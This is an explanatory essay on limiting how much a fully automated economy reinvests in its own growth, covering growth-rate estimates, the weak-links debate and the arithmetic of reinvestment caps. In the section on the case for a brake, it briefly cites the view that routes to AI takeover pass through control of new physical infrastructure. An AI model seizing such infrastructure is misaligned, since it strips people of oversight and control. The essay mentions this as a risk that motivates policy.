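# Limiting how much automated production reinvests in its own growth

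## What is the reinvestment rate of automated production, and why consider limiting it?

In automated production, AI systems and machines do nearly all the work, including making more machines. No economy runs this way today, but AI that could do most human work would make it possible, so researchers have begun to work out how such an economy would behave. Several conclude that it could grow far faster than any economy in history. Its growth rate would depend largely on what its owners did with the goods it made.

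Suppose an industrial region has automated farms, mines, power stations and a plant that builds robots. People can use part of a year's output as food, homes, cars, and robots that cook and clean. The rest can go into a second robot plant, with a mine and a power station to supply it, so that the region can make more of everything the following year. Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the same machines, materials and robotic labour could build homes as well as factories. Whoever controls the machines can therefore largely decide how to split the output.

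The reinvestment rate is the share of AI-controlled output that goes into new productive capacity, such as chips, energy, robots and factories. AI-controlled output means whatever automated production makes, no matter who legally owns it. Suppose a region's machines and buildings are worth 200 units and produce 100 units of goods a year. A tenth of this equipment wears out each year, so 20 units of output go to replacing it. Of the remaining 80, people consume 40 and the owners put 40 into additional machines. The gross reinvestment rate counts all spending on equipment, which is 60 units out of 100, or 60%. The net rate subtracts replacement from both spending and output, which leaves 40 units out of 80, or 50%. From here on, "reinvestment rate" means the net rate unless labeled gross. The next year, the region has 240 units of equipment and makes 120 units of goods. If the owners keep the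 rate at 50%, output grows by 20% a year and doubles in a little under four years.

The difference between gross and net rates matters to anyone drafting a limit. In this region, a gross rate of 20% means no growth, because all investment goes to replacements. The gap between the two rates also depends on the kind of capital. Binder's technical companion piece, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), uses US figures under which equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures only 2–4%, so an economy heavy in electronics must reinvest a lot just to maintain what it has. Replacement can also be hard to distinguish from expansion. Much recorded depreciation is obsolescence, and an owner who swaps an old chip for one that does several times the work is counted as only having replaced it.

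### Why labour has held the loop back

Machines have helped to make machines for centuries without runaway growth. People consume about four-fifths of what today's economy produces, according to Binder, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out capital, so the net reinvestment rate is very low. The rate is low mainly because of limited labor rather than thrift, since a new factory needs people to run it and people can't be manufactured. If a country doubled its machine tools without doubling its machinists, many of the tools would sit idle.

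That changes if robots and chips can do the work, because factories can make more of them. Binder calculates that a robot that costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. This assumes that the robot is as capable as the person it replaces and that robots are produced in car-industry volumes, which the price would require. But the calculation could be off by a wide margin without labour becoming the scarce input again. Using official US statistics on what each industry buys from the others, Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly once a year.

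Production could grow substantially without every job being automated. Binder argues that if one task in 20 still needed a human, workers freed from the other 19 could take it up, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This assumes that the freed workers are able and willing to do the remaining task, which may not hold if it takes years of training.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* raised a more basic doubt, arguing that production exists because somebody wants the product and asking who would buy a car every other day. On this view, the reinvestment rate would fall on its own once people had enough. Other readers answered that owners could put output into economic or military arms races, which have no natural limit. The doubt seems sound for a peaceful and contented world, but people are still some way from having enough. Binder estimates that giving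 everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is over three doublings, which would already make the economy unrecognisable.

### Two explosions, and why the industrial one starts later

Writers on AI have paid most attention to a different loop, in which AI does the research that improves AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Rapid growth in AI ability from this loop is called an intelligence explosion. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical output, caused by automated factories building more automated factories.

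Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three ways AI could speed up its own development. AI could write better AI software, where the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model. It could design better chips, which would take many months to yield a useful stock of hardware. Or AI and robots could build more chip factories, which would take years. Only building factories is physical reinvestment, so a limit on reinvestment would barely affect software improvement, which can continue on existing chips. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. If that is roughly right, a limit on reinvestment could fail to slow software improvement, which comes first.

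Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, expect the intelligence explosion to come before the industrial explosion. They expect AI to automate cognitive tasks before physical ones, because the tasks in AI research are less varied than those in the physical economy, records of how people do them are plentiful, and none of the work has to deal with real-world friction. They also expect the industrial explosion to go more slowly than the intelligence explosion once it begins. AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, compared with perhaps one to four years for robots. A developer can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but building a million units of even a perfect humanoid robot would still take years.

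The argument is good for robots that do not yet exist but weaker for machines already in use. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong observed that Tesla's cars are limited by their intelligence rather than their number, so a sufficiently capable AI would already have a large fleet to use. If generalist robots spread widely before AI can run them well, the gap between the two explosions could be short.

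### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

With AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work but AI tells them how. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch each task, correct mistakes as they happen and coordinate large projects. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, and the summary on its forum version adds "within a few years". The estimate multiplies three guesses: individual workers become twice as productive, firms become three times as well run, and the manual workforce doubles as office workers change jobs. These guesses look generous. The figure for firms supposes that AI could lift the average firm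 to about the level of today's best. A commenter noted that manual workers far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, so there may not be enough office staff to double the manual workforce. The researcher David Manheim objected instead that the estimate is too low if the best workers are many times better than the average. Whatever its size, the gain happens only once, because people remain the scarce input and automated production still cannot expand itself without their labour.

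It ends with fully autonomous robot factories. The authors picture an array of factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Together, the factories could reproduce the whole array without any single robot having to copy itself. The authors estimate that the stock of robots would initially double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots.

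They reach that figure in two ways. In 2022, US manufacturing produced value equal to about half that of its physical capital, which suggests that such capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this time by a factor of two to four. The second method, which they trust less, starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. Working day and night at twice the average pace, it would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because robots multiplying that fast would need new factories, then shorten it again to allow for cheap AI labour in making the robots.

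Neither calculation is very reliable. The one for manufacturing leaves out mines and power grids, which would also have to expand, and the paper's appendix ends with a less precise doubling time for robots, "on the order of a few years". Binder's estimate from industry statistics is also near a year, but it isn't fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest the manufacturing approach. The evidence probably supports nothing more precise than a doubling time of one to a few years.

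Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen with experience in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. They have no reliable data on how robot costs fall with experience.

*The Industrial Explosion* suggests doubling times of days or weeks for nanotechnology, meaning machines on a very small scale that can build almost anything. It argues by analogy with living things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so machines might eventually do something similar. Readers disagreed about how well the analogy holds. One saw no reason why evolution should have found the fastest possible rate. Another pointed out that a solar-powered factory must first collect the energy it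 takes to make the next set of panels. Fruit flies skip this step because they eat food that something else has grown. But a third reader replied that duckweed, which also lives on sunlight, doubles within days.

A limit on reinvestment would matter most in the era of robot factories. While people still do the physical work, the need for labour already slows growth. With nanotechnology, a limit may come too late to help, because production that doubles every two weeks could double 26 times between a regulator's annual figures.

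### The case for a brake

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to transforming the economy and the balance of power. If output doubles every year, takeoff could be over within one or two terms of government, and legislatures, courts and treaty negotiations seldom move that fast. Slower reinvestment would give them more time to adapt, and give safety researchers more time to learn how to make AI systems trustworthy before those systems run most of the physical world. Davidson and Hadshar observe that many routes to an AI takeover pass through control of new physical infrastructure, so building it faster would bring the danger closer. Power among people could also shift abruptly. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production, which would also mean a far larger capacity to make weapons. A government whose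 machines supply both its revenue and its army would need its citizens less. Limiting reinvestment would not remove any of these dangers, but it would give rivals and citizens more time to respond. It would also delay the relief of hunger, disease and poverty that the same machines could bring.

Current proposals for pacing AI mostly target research and computing. For example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. Few proposals would limit economic reinvestment, perhaps partly because there is little work on the subject. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation from January 2026, estimates that the industrial explosion gets about 1% of the attention that the intelligence explosion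 gets.

The closest thing to a detailed example is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence until 2040. Countries in the scenario cap their production of robots and of compute, the computing capacity of the chips that train and run AI. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the scenario's provision for permits, which Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of the scenario, present as a way for nations to cap growth itself. However, the scheme limits the number of machines without capping the share of output that owners may reinvest.

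Any limit of either sort would need a measure, a point of control and a reason to comply. The reinvestment rate is hard to measure because owners could relabel new machines as replacements. If the owners in the example above did this with a quarter of their 40 units of new machines, their reported net rate would fall from 50% to 43%, even though they had built just as many machines. A regulator could not inspect every factory, so it would look for a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that limiting them limits every later stage. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, since automated workers of every kind need them.

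The hardest part may be giving states a reason to comply. Binder argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so if one state forbids the robots, a neighbouring state will build them and collect the profits. In *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a Forethought interview from July 2026, Binder argues more generally that competition makes it unstable to hold growth down, because whoever reinvests less falls behind whoever reinvests more, and the gap compounds.

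## How fast could automated production grow without a limit?

How fast an automated economy can grow depends on how much equipment it takes to make new equipment and how quickly equipment wears out. Binder measured both across US industry and estimated that output could double about once a year. The principle is easier to see in an economy with only two industries.

### A two-industry example

Suppose the only industries are machine works and steel mills, which run on the same kind of machine and need no workers. To make one machine a year, the works needs one machine already in place and 2 tonnes of steel. The mills consume a fifth of their own steel, so they have to make 2.5 tonnes to deliver 2. Each tonne of yearly steel output needs 0.4 of a machine, so 2.5 tonnes need one machine. So two machines, one in each industry, can make one new machine a year.

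An economy with 100 machines would put 50 in each industry and make 50 new ones a year. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, 10 of the 50 are replacements and the other 40 are additions. Provided that each new machine starts work as soon as it is ready, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.40 a year and doubles in 1.7 years. The same answer comes from an equation, in which *g* is the growth rate:

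2 × (*g* + 0.1) = 1

The 2 is the number of machines needed to make one new machine a year, and *g* + 0.1 is the fraction of the stock that the economy must build each year to cover growth and wear.

The economy reaches this speed only if its industries are in the right proportions. With 70 machines in the works and 30 in the mills, the mills could deliver 60 tonnes of steel, enough for 30 new machines. Forty machines in the works would stand idle, and after replacing the 10 that wore out, the economy would add only 20. At the maximum growth rate, both industries expand at the same rate and no machines are idle, a condition economists call balanced growth.

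Suppose each machine needs a robot to run it, and the robot costs a twentieth as much as the machine and wears out at the same rate. The economy has to reproduce the robots too, so the 2 in the equation becomes 2.1 and growth falls from 0.40 to 0.38. Even if that price is ten times too low, so that the 2 becomes 3 and growth falls to 0.23, the economy still doubles in three years, because robots are a small part of what it has to build.

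### From two industries to 398

Real economies have far more industries, and each buys from many others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to record these purchases, and the mathematician John von Neumann later showed how to calculate the fastest growth such a system allows. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* applies von Neumann's method to the 2017 US tables, divided into 398 sectors. For every sector, Binder works out which goods it uses up per dollar of output, what equipment and buildings it needs in place, and how much of that capital it must replace each year. The equation for balanced growth is then

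*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

In this equation, *x* lists what each sector produces. *Ax* is the part that other sectors use up as inputs, *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, and *gBx* expands the capital stock at rate *g*. There is no term for household consumption because the maximum growth rate is the rate when households consume nothing. A theorem about matrices guarantees that one mix of industries can all grow at the same rate, and that this rate is the highest possible. In the two-industry example, that mix was 50 machines in each industry and the rate was 0.40.

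The capital data cover only about 70 industries, fewer than the purchase data, so Binder gives each detailed sector the capital needs of its broader group. Private industry also relies on public roads, water systems and power utilities, and including them raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

Binder replaces workers by adding two sectors, one for robots and one for computing. Each $30,000 robot body does the physical work of about four full-time employees. Replacing any worker, manual or not, also requires computing from a data centre. A $425,000 server, including its share of the building, power and cooling, provides enough computing to replace about 130 workers. The figure of 130 relies on the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing would match a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans four orders of magnitude.

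Growth also depends on how much of the time factories run. At emergency utilisation, plants operate day and night, as they might in a war, with normal stops for maintenance. Round-the-clock use, at 168 hours a week, allows no stops. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two. The table gives the maximum growth rate per year, with each row adding a cost to the row above.

| Included in the calculation | Emergency utilisation | Round-the-clock use |
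|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing in place of workers | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The last row corresponds to doubling times of 1.2 years and about nine months. If factories ran no harder than they do today, the rate would be 0.45 and output would double in about a year and a half.

Delays matter more when an economy grows faster, because tying up materials in an unfinished factory forgoes more growth. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders commit materials gradually, so a six-month average wait means a project of about a year. Waits of six months for equipment and two years for structures would cut the growth rate in the second row from 0.79 to 0.46, which is still a doubling every year and a half.

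### How sturdy the estimate is

Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth at emergency utilisation would fall only from 0.79 to 0.46, before counting mining costs and delays. At today's utilisation, output would double in a little over two years.

Energy is a bigger problem, and it makes the table's final figures look too high. Binder calculates that building the capital for an economy four times today's size would largely exhaust the world's oil. Coal would last, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. The table accounts for the switch away from fossil fuels by roughly doubling the capital that mining and drilling need, which gives a rate of 0.70. But when Binder models full electrification directly, growth before construction delays is only 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, both at projected 2030 costs. The solar case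 includes only four hours of storage, too little to run a factory through the night. A fully electric economy would therefore probably grow more slowly than 0.59. In a later article, Binder estimates that its doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

Metals are less of a constraint. Copper is the hardest case because the copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. An economy ten times larger would have to mine ore containing around 0.15%. At about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it takes at least a hundred times as much energy. But aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, and Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

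Binder also repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose capital data look unreliable. The rate for the United States is also 0.54, compared with 0.61 from its own more detailed tables. So the result is not peculiar to American industry. But the check uses the same method throughout and leaves out China, the world's largest manufacturer.

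The estimate is cautious in that Binder holds technology fixed at 2017 methods, which were designed around human workers. An economy full of AI researchers would surely improve on them. But other assumptions make the estimate an upper limit that no economy would reach quickly. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, construction and machinery make up 37% of output, compared with 6% in the United States today. Building up those industries would take time, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that energy output would take about four years to double for the first time. People would also consume part of what the economy made, leaving less to reinvest.

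### Growth without new ideas

Economists usually attribute long-run growth in rich countries to new ideas, but Binder's economy grows without any. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains why the usual rule would no longer hold. While labour is the scarce input, growth depends on technology that makes each worker more productive, and that technology has advanced at about 2% a year.

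If machines can do everything workers do, output is *AK* + *BL*, where *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* and *B* are what one machine and one worker can produce. *A* is then the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. In the two-industry example, *A* was a half, and subtracting the tenth of machines that wore out gave growth of 0.40. Growth continues at that rate even if *A* never improves, and speeds up if it does. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research without automating production has a less certain effect, since research may run into its own limits.

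Trammell and Korinek also consider what happens if some input, such as land, cannot be reproduced. Growth would eventually stop if technology did not improve. With steady technical progress, growth would settle at the rate of progress divided by the fixed input's share of income. Suppose technology improves by 1% a year. If two-thirds of income goes to inputs that cannot be accumulated, mainly labour, the economy grows by 1.5% a year. If automation leaves land as the only such input, with a 5% share of income, the economy grows by 20% a year. Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will stop growth soon, since people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight.

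Their review describes a mechanism and doesn't forecast its effects or estimate how likely full automation is. It does suggest that automation doesn't require a breakthrough in robotics. If machines that can do all work can be built, however expensive they are, rising wages will eventually make them worth building.

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, published by the policy group Foundation for American Innovation, argues that forecasts of far faster growth deserve suspicion because history shows that keeping a leading economy growing at 3% is already very hard. This is a reasonable prior, but the historical record comes entirely from economies that could not manufacture workers.

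### The weak-links objection

A more developed objection is that machines will take over most tasks, but the remaining tasks will still limit total output. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti treat production as a chain of tasks in which an abundance of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is zero if inputs must be used in fixed proportions. When it is below one, even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

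Suppose cognitive labour makes up a third of the economy, and AI did all of that work at infinite speed and no cost. GDP would rise by 18%. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, and infinite software would raise GDP by less than 2%. The history of computing seems to support this. Jones (2026) points out in the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a phone now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as a chip of the early 1970s, yet information technology still earns only a few per cent of US income. The price of computing collapsed as it became abundant, and the tasks that were still scarce continued to limit growth.

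Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth. If AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% above their old trend. If machines across the whole economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In a talk Jones gave about a month after this version of the paper, the 2040 figure had risen to 13%. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary.

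The historical evidence is also less certain than the simulations suggest. To measure how many tasks firms had automated in each year, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". They find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across private business. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that lower bound drops to 0.1 points. The dates in the simulations depend on the exact estimates, though the weak-links argument does not.

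Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examine a wider set of obstacles to growth ten or more times faster than today's, including regulation, physical bottlenecks in production, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend, and slow automation. They think most of these obstacles are unlikely to be decisive, but they warn against high confidence that explosive growth will happen.

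### Binder's reply

In response to the weak-links objection, Binder argues that people can move to the tasks that still need them, so production could grow 20-fold even if one task in 20 still needed people. Jones and Tonetti consider a similar case, in which 5% of tasks can never be automated. With their elasticity of 0.3, perfect automation of the other 95% multiplies output by only about 3.6.

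The figure of 3.6 assumes that people do the same amount of work on the remaining tasks as before, while the figure of 20 comes from moving everyone into those tasks. In the simplest version of Jones and Tonetti's model, where people start out doing every task and are equally good at all of them, the two effects multiply and output grows about 70-fold before it stalls. That is an upper bound, since not everyone could do the last tasks, but it shows that output could grow enormously before a few hard-to-automate tasks stopped it. Jones and Tonetti are right that growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve, which they put at 0.5% a year. Binder expects the machine economy to have automated the last tasks by then, which is a guess about technology.

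Binder also argues that many of the tasks that are hardest to imagine machines doing have no role in making machines. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may resist automation for decades are caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Running a kindergarten class, for example, isn't part of making robots. Wiring fits the argument less well, because construction is about a fifth of the fastest-growing economy. But robots might avoid the hardest part of that work by putting up new buildings designed for them instead of renovating old ones.

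Trammell and Korinek's review supports this distinction by describing an economy in which machines can make machines but consumer services still depend on people. The stock of machines grows rapidly, while the need for labour can still hold back consumption. GDP might then rise slowly even as industrial capacity doubled every year or two, since robots and steel would become cheap and most spending would shift to services. Jones and Tonetti forecast income and Binder forecasts physical output, so both forecasts could be right.

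### Technology or economics?

Much of the disagreement is about technology. Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth once machines can do every task, because their equation for output then reduces to the one Trammell and Korinek use. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, so the main dispute is when general-purpose robots will arrive. Bayesian Investor expects robots as capable as a typical person around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040, and thinks Jones's slower scenario implies that such robots arrive in the 2040s or later. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise attributes most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

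Binder's input-output model supports the point about elasticity. It assumes fixed proportions, so it allows even less substitution between inputs than Jones and Tonetti do, yet growth is still fast because the economy can make more of every input. With fixed proportions, however, a single component that the economy could not make, or one kind of repair that only people could do, would eventually hold back everything that depended on it.

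Even if everyone agreed on what robots could do, economists would still dispute how easily workers could move into the remaining tasks, how far firms could redesign production to avoid those tasks, and how much owners would choose to reinvest. Binder's calculation doesn't settle these questions, or whether full automation will come at all. The person who crossposted Forethought's interview with Binder to the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right. The calculation is good evidence that physical production would not hold growth to a few per cent once machines could do the work, but it doesn't help predict when they will be able to.

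### When a cap would have something to do

At 2.5% growth, output takes about 28 years to double. A cap on reinvestment would have little growth to slow, and a strict one would mostly make people poorer. At the 13% in Jones's faster scenario, output doubles in a little over five years, which is quick by historical standards but leaves governments some time to react. At Binder's growth rate of 0.59, it doubles within one or two budget cycles.

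Governments could design a limit before settling which of these is right, by having it take effect only if automated industry starts to grow much faster than industry does now. Such a limit would do little harm if that never happened. GDP would be a poor trigger, because it could keep growing at its usual rate while the stock of machines multiplied. Output of machinery, electricity and robots would give earlier warning, as would the amount of human labour still needed to make machines.

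AI could pose serious risks even if automated production grew slowly. In the paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring some of its dangers forward, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. Someone could use an AI with superhuman software skills to attack the financial system or a virology lab long before robots could build factories, and a cap on reinvestment would do almost nothing to prevent such an attack.

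## How much would a lower reinvestment rate slow growth?

In an economy whose machines can make more of everything they need, growth is roughly proportional to the share of output that goes back into machines. If owners halve that share, output takes about twice as long to double. But the share has to be very low before growth slows to near today's rate, and better technology or money from outside the automated sector can offset much of the slowdown.

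### The basic relation

By definition, an automated economy that reinvests all its net output grows at its maximum growth rate. If the maximum is 0.8 a year, 100 units of equipment must produce 80 units of net output, all of which becomes new equipment. If the owners reinvest only half of the 80, they add 40 units and the economy grows at 0.4 a year. So

growth rate = net reinvestment rate × maximum growth rate

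The maximum growth rate of 0.8 a year is illustrative, but it is close to the 0.79 that Binder calculated for US industry at emergency utilisation, before accounting for mining costs and construction delays. At that maximum, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles in just under 21 months, which Binder rounds to 20. To double in ten years instead, it would need to grow at 0.0693 a year, so it would reinvest 0.0693 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.7%, of its output.

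| Net reinvestment rate | Doubling time if the maximum is 0.8 | Output after ten years if the maximum is 0.8 | Doubling time if the maximum is 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 months | 3,000 times larger | 5 months |
| 50% | 21 months | 55 times larger | 10 months |
| 20% | 4.3 years | 5 times larger | 2.2 years |
| 8.7% | 10 years | twice as large | 5 years |
| 4.3% | 20 years | 1.4 times larger | 10 years |

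Cuts to the reinvestment rate lengthen the doubling time most when the rate is already low. Going from 100% to 50% adds about ten months to each doubling, while going from 10% to 5% adds almost nine years. This also makes a tight cap sensitive to mistakes. If the cap is 8.7% but owners reinvest 13.7% because the regulator has missed some new machines, output doubles in about six years instead of ten. The same five-point error at a rate of 50% would shorten the doubling time by only two months.

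Capping reinvestment at a fixed share of output slows exponential growth but doesn't end it. An economy that reinvests 8.7% of its output still grows 32-fold in 50 years and about a thousandfold in a century, because 8.7% of a larger output buys more machines. To keep the number of machines added each year constant, a regulator would have to halve the permitted share every time output doubled. Growth stops only if the net reinvestment rate is zero and machines don't improve.

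A cap of 8.7% would also be far below what owners would probably choose. *The AI Industrial Explosion* collects estimates of how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. In a standard model of saving, these estimates imply that a planner who cares about future consumption nearly as much as present consumption would reinvest between half and all of output. People might save much less if they thought a catastrophe could stop them enjoying the results, but competition between firms and between states would push them to save more. Owners would therefore have a strong incentive to get around such a cap.

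The relation is an approximation, partly because it assumes consumer goods need as much equipment per unit of output as machines do. If they needed twice as much, as housing might, an 8.7% cap would lengthen the doubling time to about 19 years. Construction delays cause an error in the opposite direction, because they slow growth less when growth is already slow. Binder's maximum is 0.70 before delays and 0.59 after them, and the right figure for a tightly capped economy would be closer to 0.70. A regulator who used 0.59 would set the cap for a ten-year doubling at 11.7%, but output would double in under nine years.

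### Gross rates and replacement

A cap on gross reinvestment covers replacements as well as additions. The relation then becomes

growth rate = gross reinvestment rate × gross output per unit of equipment − wear

Suppose a tenth of equipment wears out each year and the maximum growth rate is 0.8. Then 100 units of equipment produce 90 units of gross output, of which 10 units, or 11%, go to replacement. Doubling every ten years takes another 6.9 units, for a total of 16.9, or about 19% of gross output. A gross cap of 19% therefore allows the same growth as a net cap of 8.7%. A gross cap of 11% stops growth, and a lower one shrinks the economy.

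A gross cap is simpler to state than a net cap, and the regulator doesn't have to decide which machines are replacements. But its effect depends heavily on how fast equipment wears out. If owners moved to equipment that lost 20% a year but kept the same maximum growth rate, replacement would take 20 units out of 100, and the 19% cap would make the economy shrink slightly. If equipment became twice as productive and lasted as long as before, output could double in under three years under the same cap, compared with nearly five under the 8.7% net cap. The regulator would therefore have to revise a gross cap more often.

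### How technical progress erodes a cap

If better technology doubles the maximum growth rate from 0.8 to 1.6, the net reinvestment cap needed for output to double every ten years falls from 8.7% to about 4.3%. If the cap stays at 8.7%, output doubles every five years.

Such an increase may not require any new inventions. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how much faster an automated economy could grow if it chose its production methods from scratch, using only techniques that exist or have existed. With no human workers, firms could do without offices, driver's cabs, payroll systems and much of their management. Assuming AI has shortened construction times, Binder estimates that these savings would raise the maximum growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. The starting figure differs from those in Part 1 because Binder gives each industry its own delays. Better-run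 plants, cheaper equipment with a shorter life and greater use of robot labour in place of specialised machinery would raise the maximum to about 1.28.

Some of the methods that allow the fastest growth are old. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed for each tonne of steel. When robots make labour cheap, a steel mill designed in 1947 for a large workforce can become the better investment because it needs less capital. Binder lets the economy choose among methods used in 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, and finds that the maximum could reach 1.7 to 1.8 when this choice is combined with most of the other changes.

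Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year. At those speeds, limiting growth to one doubling every ten years would mean capping reinvestment at between 6.9% and 3.5%. The upper half of the range is much less certain, since it relies on comparing goods across 70 years and on guesses about how flimsy equipment can get. The savings from removing human workplaces are the most convincing part, and they would come early, because firms would leave those workplaces out of the first plants they built. A cap would not discourage any of these changes, since owners who could add only a few machines a year would want the most output from each one.

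Factories can also run for longer, which requires no investment. With robots and computing replacing workers, Binder's maximum is 0.56 if plants keep today's hours and 1.26 if they run every hour of the week. A regulator who assumed today's hours and wanted output to take ten years to double would cap reinvestment at 12.4%. If plants then ran continuously, output would jump once as idle machines came into use, and afterwards double every four and a half years.

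The problem is harder if growth itself improves technology. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which production generates data and the data makes machines more productive. In a simple case, output is productivity times capital, and people save a fixed share of output. If productivity stays the same, the economy grows at a constant rate. If productivity rises by a fixed percentage with every doubling of output, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and in the model output becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens even when each new batch of data helps less than the one before, because old data doesn't wear out.

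No real economy could produce infinite output, and shortages of land, energy or raw materials would slow growth well before then. Capping reinvestment at a fixed share of output would make this process take longer, but growth would still follow the same pattern. Farboodi and colleagues also find that more data produces only finite growth if the stock of capital is fixed. Freezing the number of machines would therefore stop the feedback loop, whereas allowing a small share of output to go into new ones would only slow it.

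The faster machines improve with experience, the sooner a fixed cap would fail. *The Industrial Explosion* estimated that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If that range applied to the whole automated economy and a regulator fixed the cap at 8.7%, the growth rate would rise gradually, doubling after about seven years at the fast end of the range and 36 years at the slow end. Even in the slow case, someone would need to be able to tighten the cap.

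A regulator could hold growth to a target without knowing the maximum growth rate, by lowering the reinvested share whenever growth exceeded the target. If output were doubling in five years instead of the targeted ten, the share would have to halve. Each cut would cancel investments that owners had already planned, so the regulator would need the power to tighten the cap repeatedly against their opposition.

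### The first few years

The arithmetic so far applies to an automated economy whose industries are already in the right proportions for growth. Today's economy is far from those proportions. Binder modelled how it could reach them, using the 2017 US tables grouped into 71 industries. In the model, a planner decides each year how much of every industry's capacity to use and where to build more, without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. Binder measures progress mainly by the output of utilities, which include electricity, because everything needs energy and energy supply is slow to expand.

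If factories run at emergency utilisation and the economy invests 50% of its output, utilities double in about 2.6 years. If it invests 20%, they double in just under six years. Raising the investment rate above about 70% doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make machines and buildings are already expanding as fast as they can. So a cap of 75% would have no effect in these years, and a cap of 50% would delay the doubling by only a couple of months.

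The reinvestment rate matters more once this bottleneck eases. With an average construction delay of half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years if the economy invests 50% of output and 5.3 years if it invests 30%. The second doubling takes another 2.3 years at 50% and 3.2 years at 30%. So the lower rate lengthens the first doubling by about a quarter and the second by about two-fifths. In a fully converted economy, it would lengthen each doubling by more than two-thirds.

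These reinvestment rates are gross and apply to the whole economy, not only to AI-controlled output. That makes the 20% case less reassuring, because gross private investment in the United States, including housing, is already about 18% of GDP. For energy output to double in about six years, Americans would hardly have to save more than they do now and would mainly have to change what they invest in.

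Owners could also get around a cap on new investment by converting existing buildings and machines. Even if they could recover nearly all the value of the capital they took apart, Binder finds that this would speed up the first doubling by a few months at most, because most existing capital is either in use or, like housing, of little help in building factories.

### Money from outside

A cap on AI-controlled output alone would miss most of the investment in the early years, when automated factories are still a small part of the economy and the money to build more of them comes largely from ordinary firms, banks and governments.

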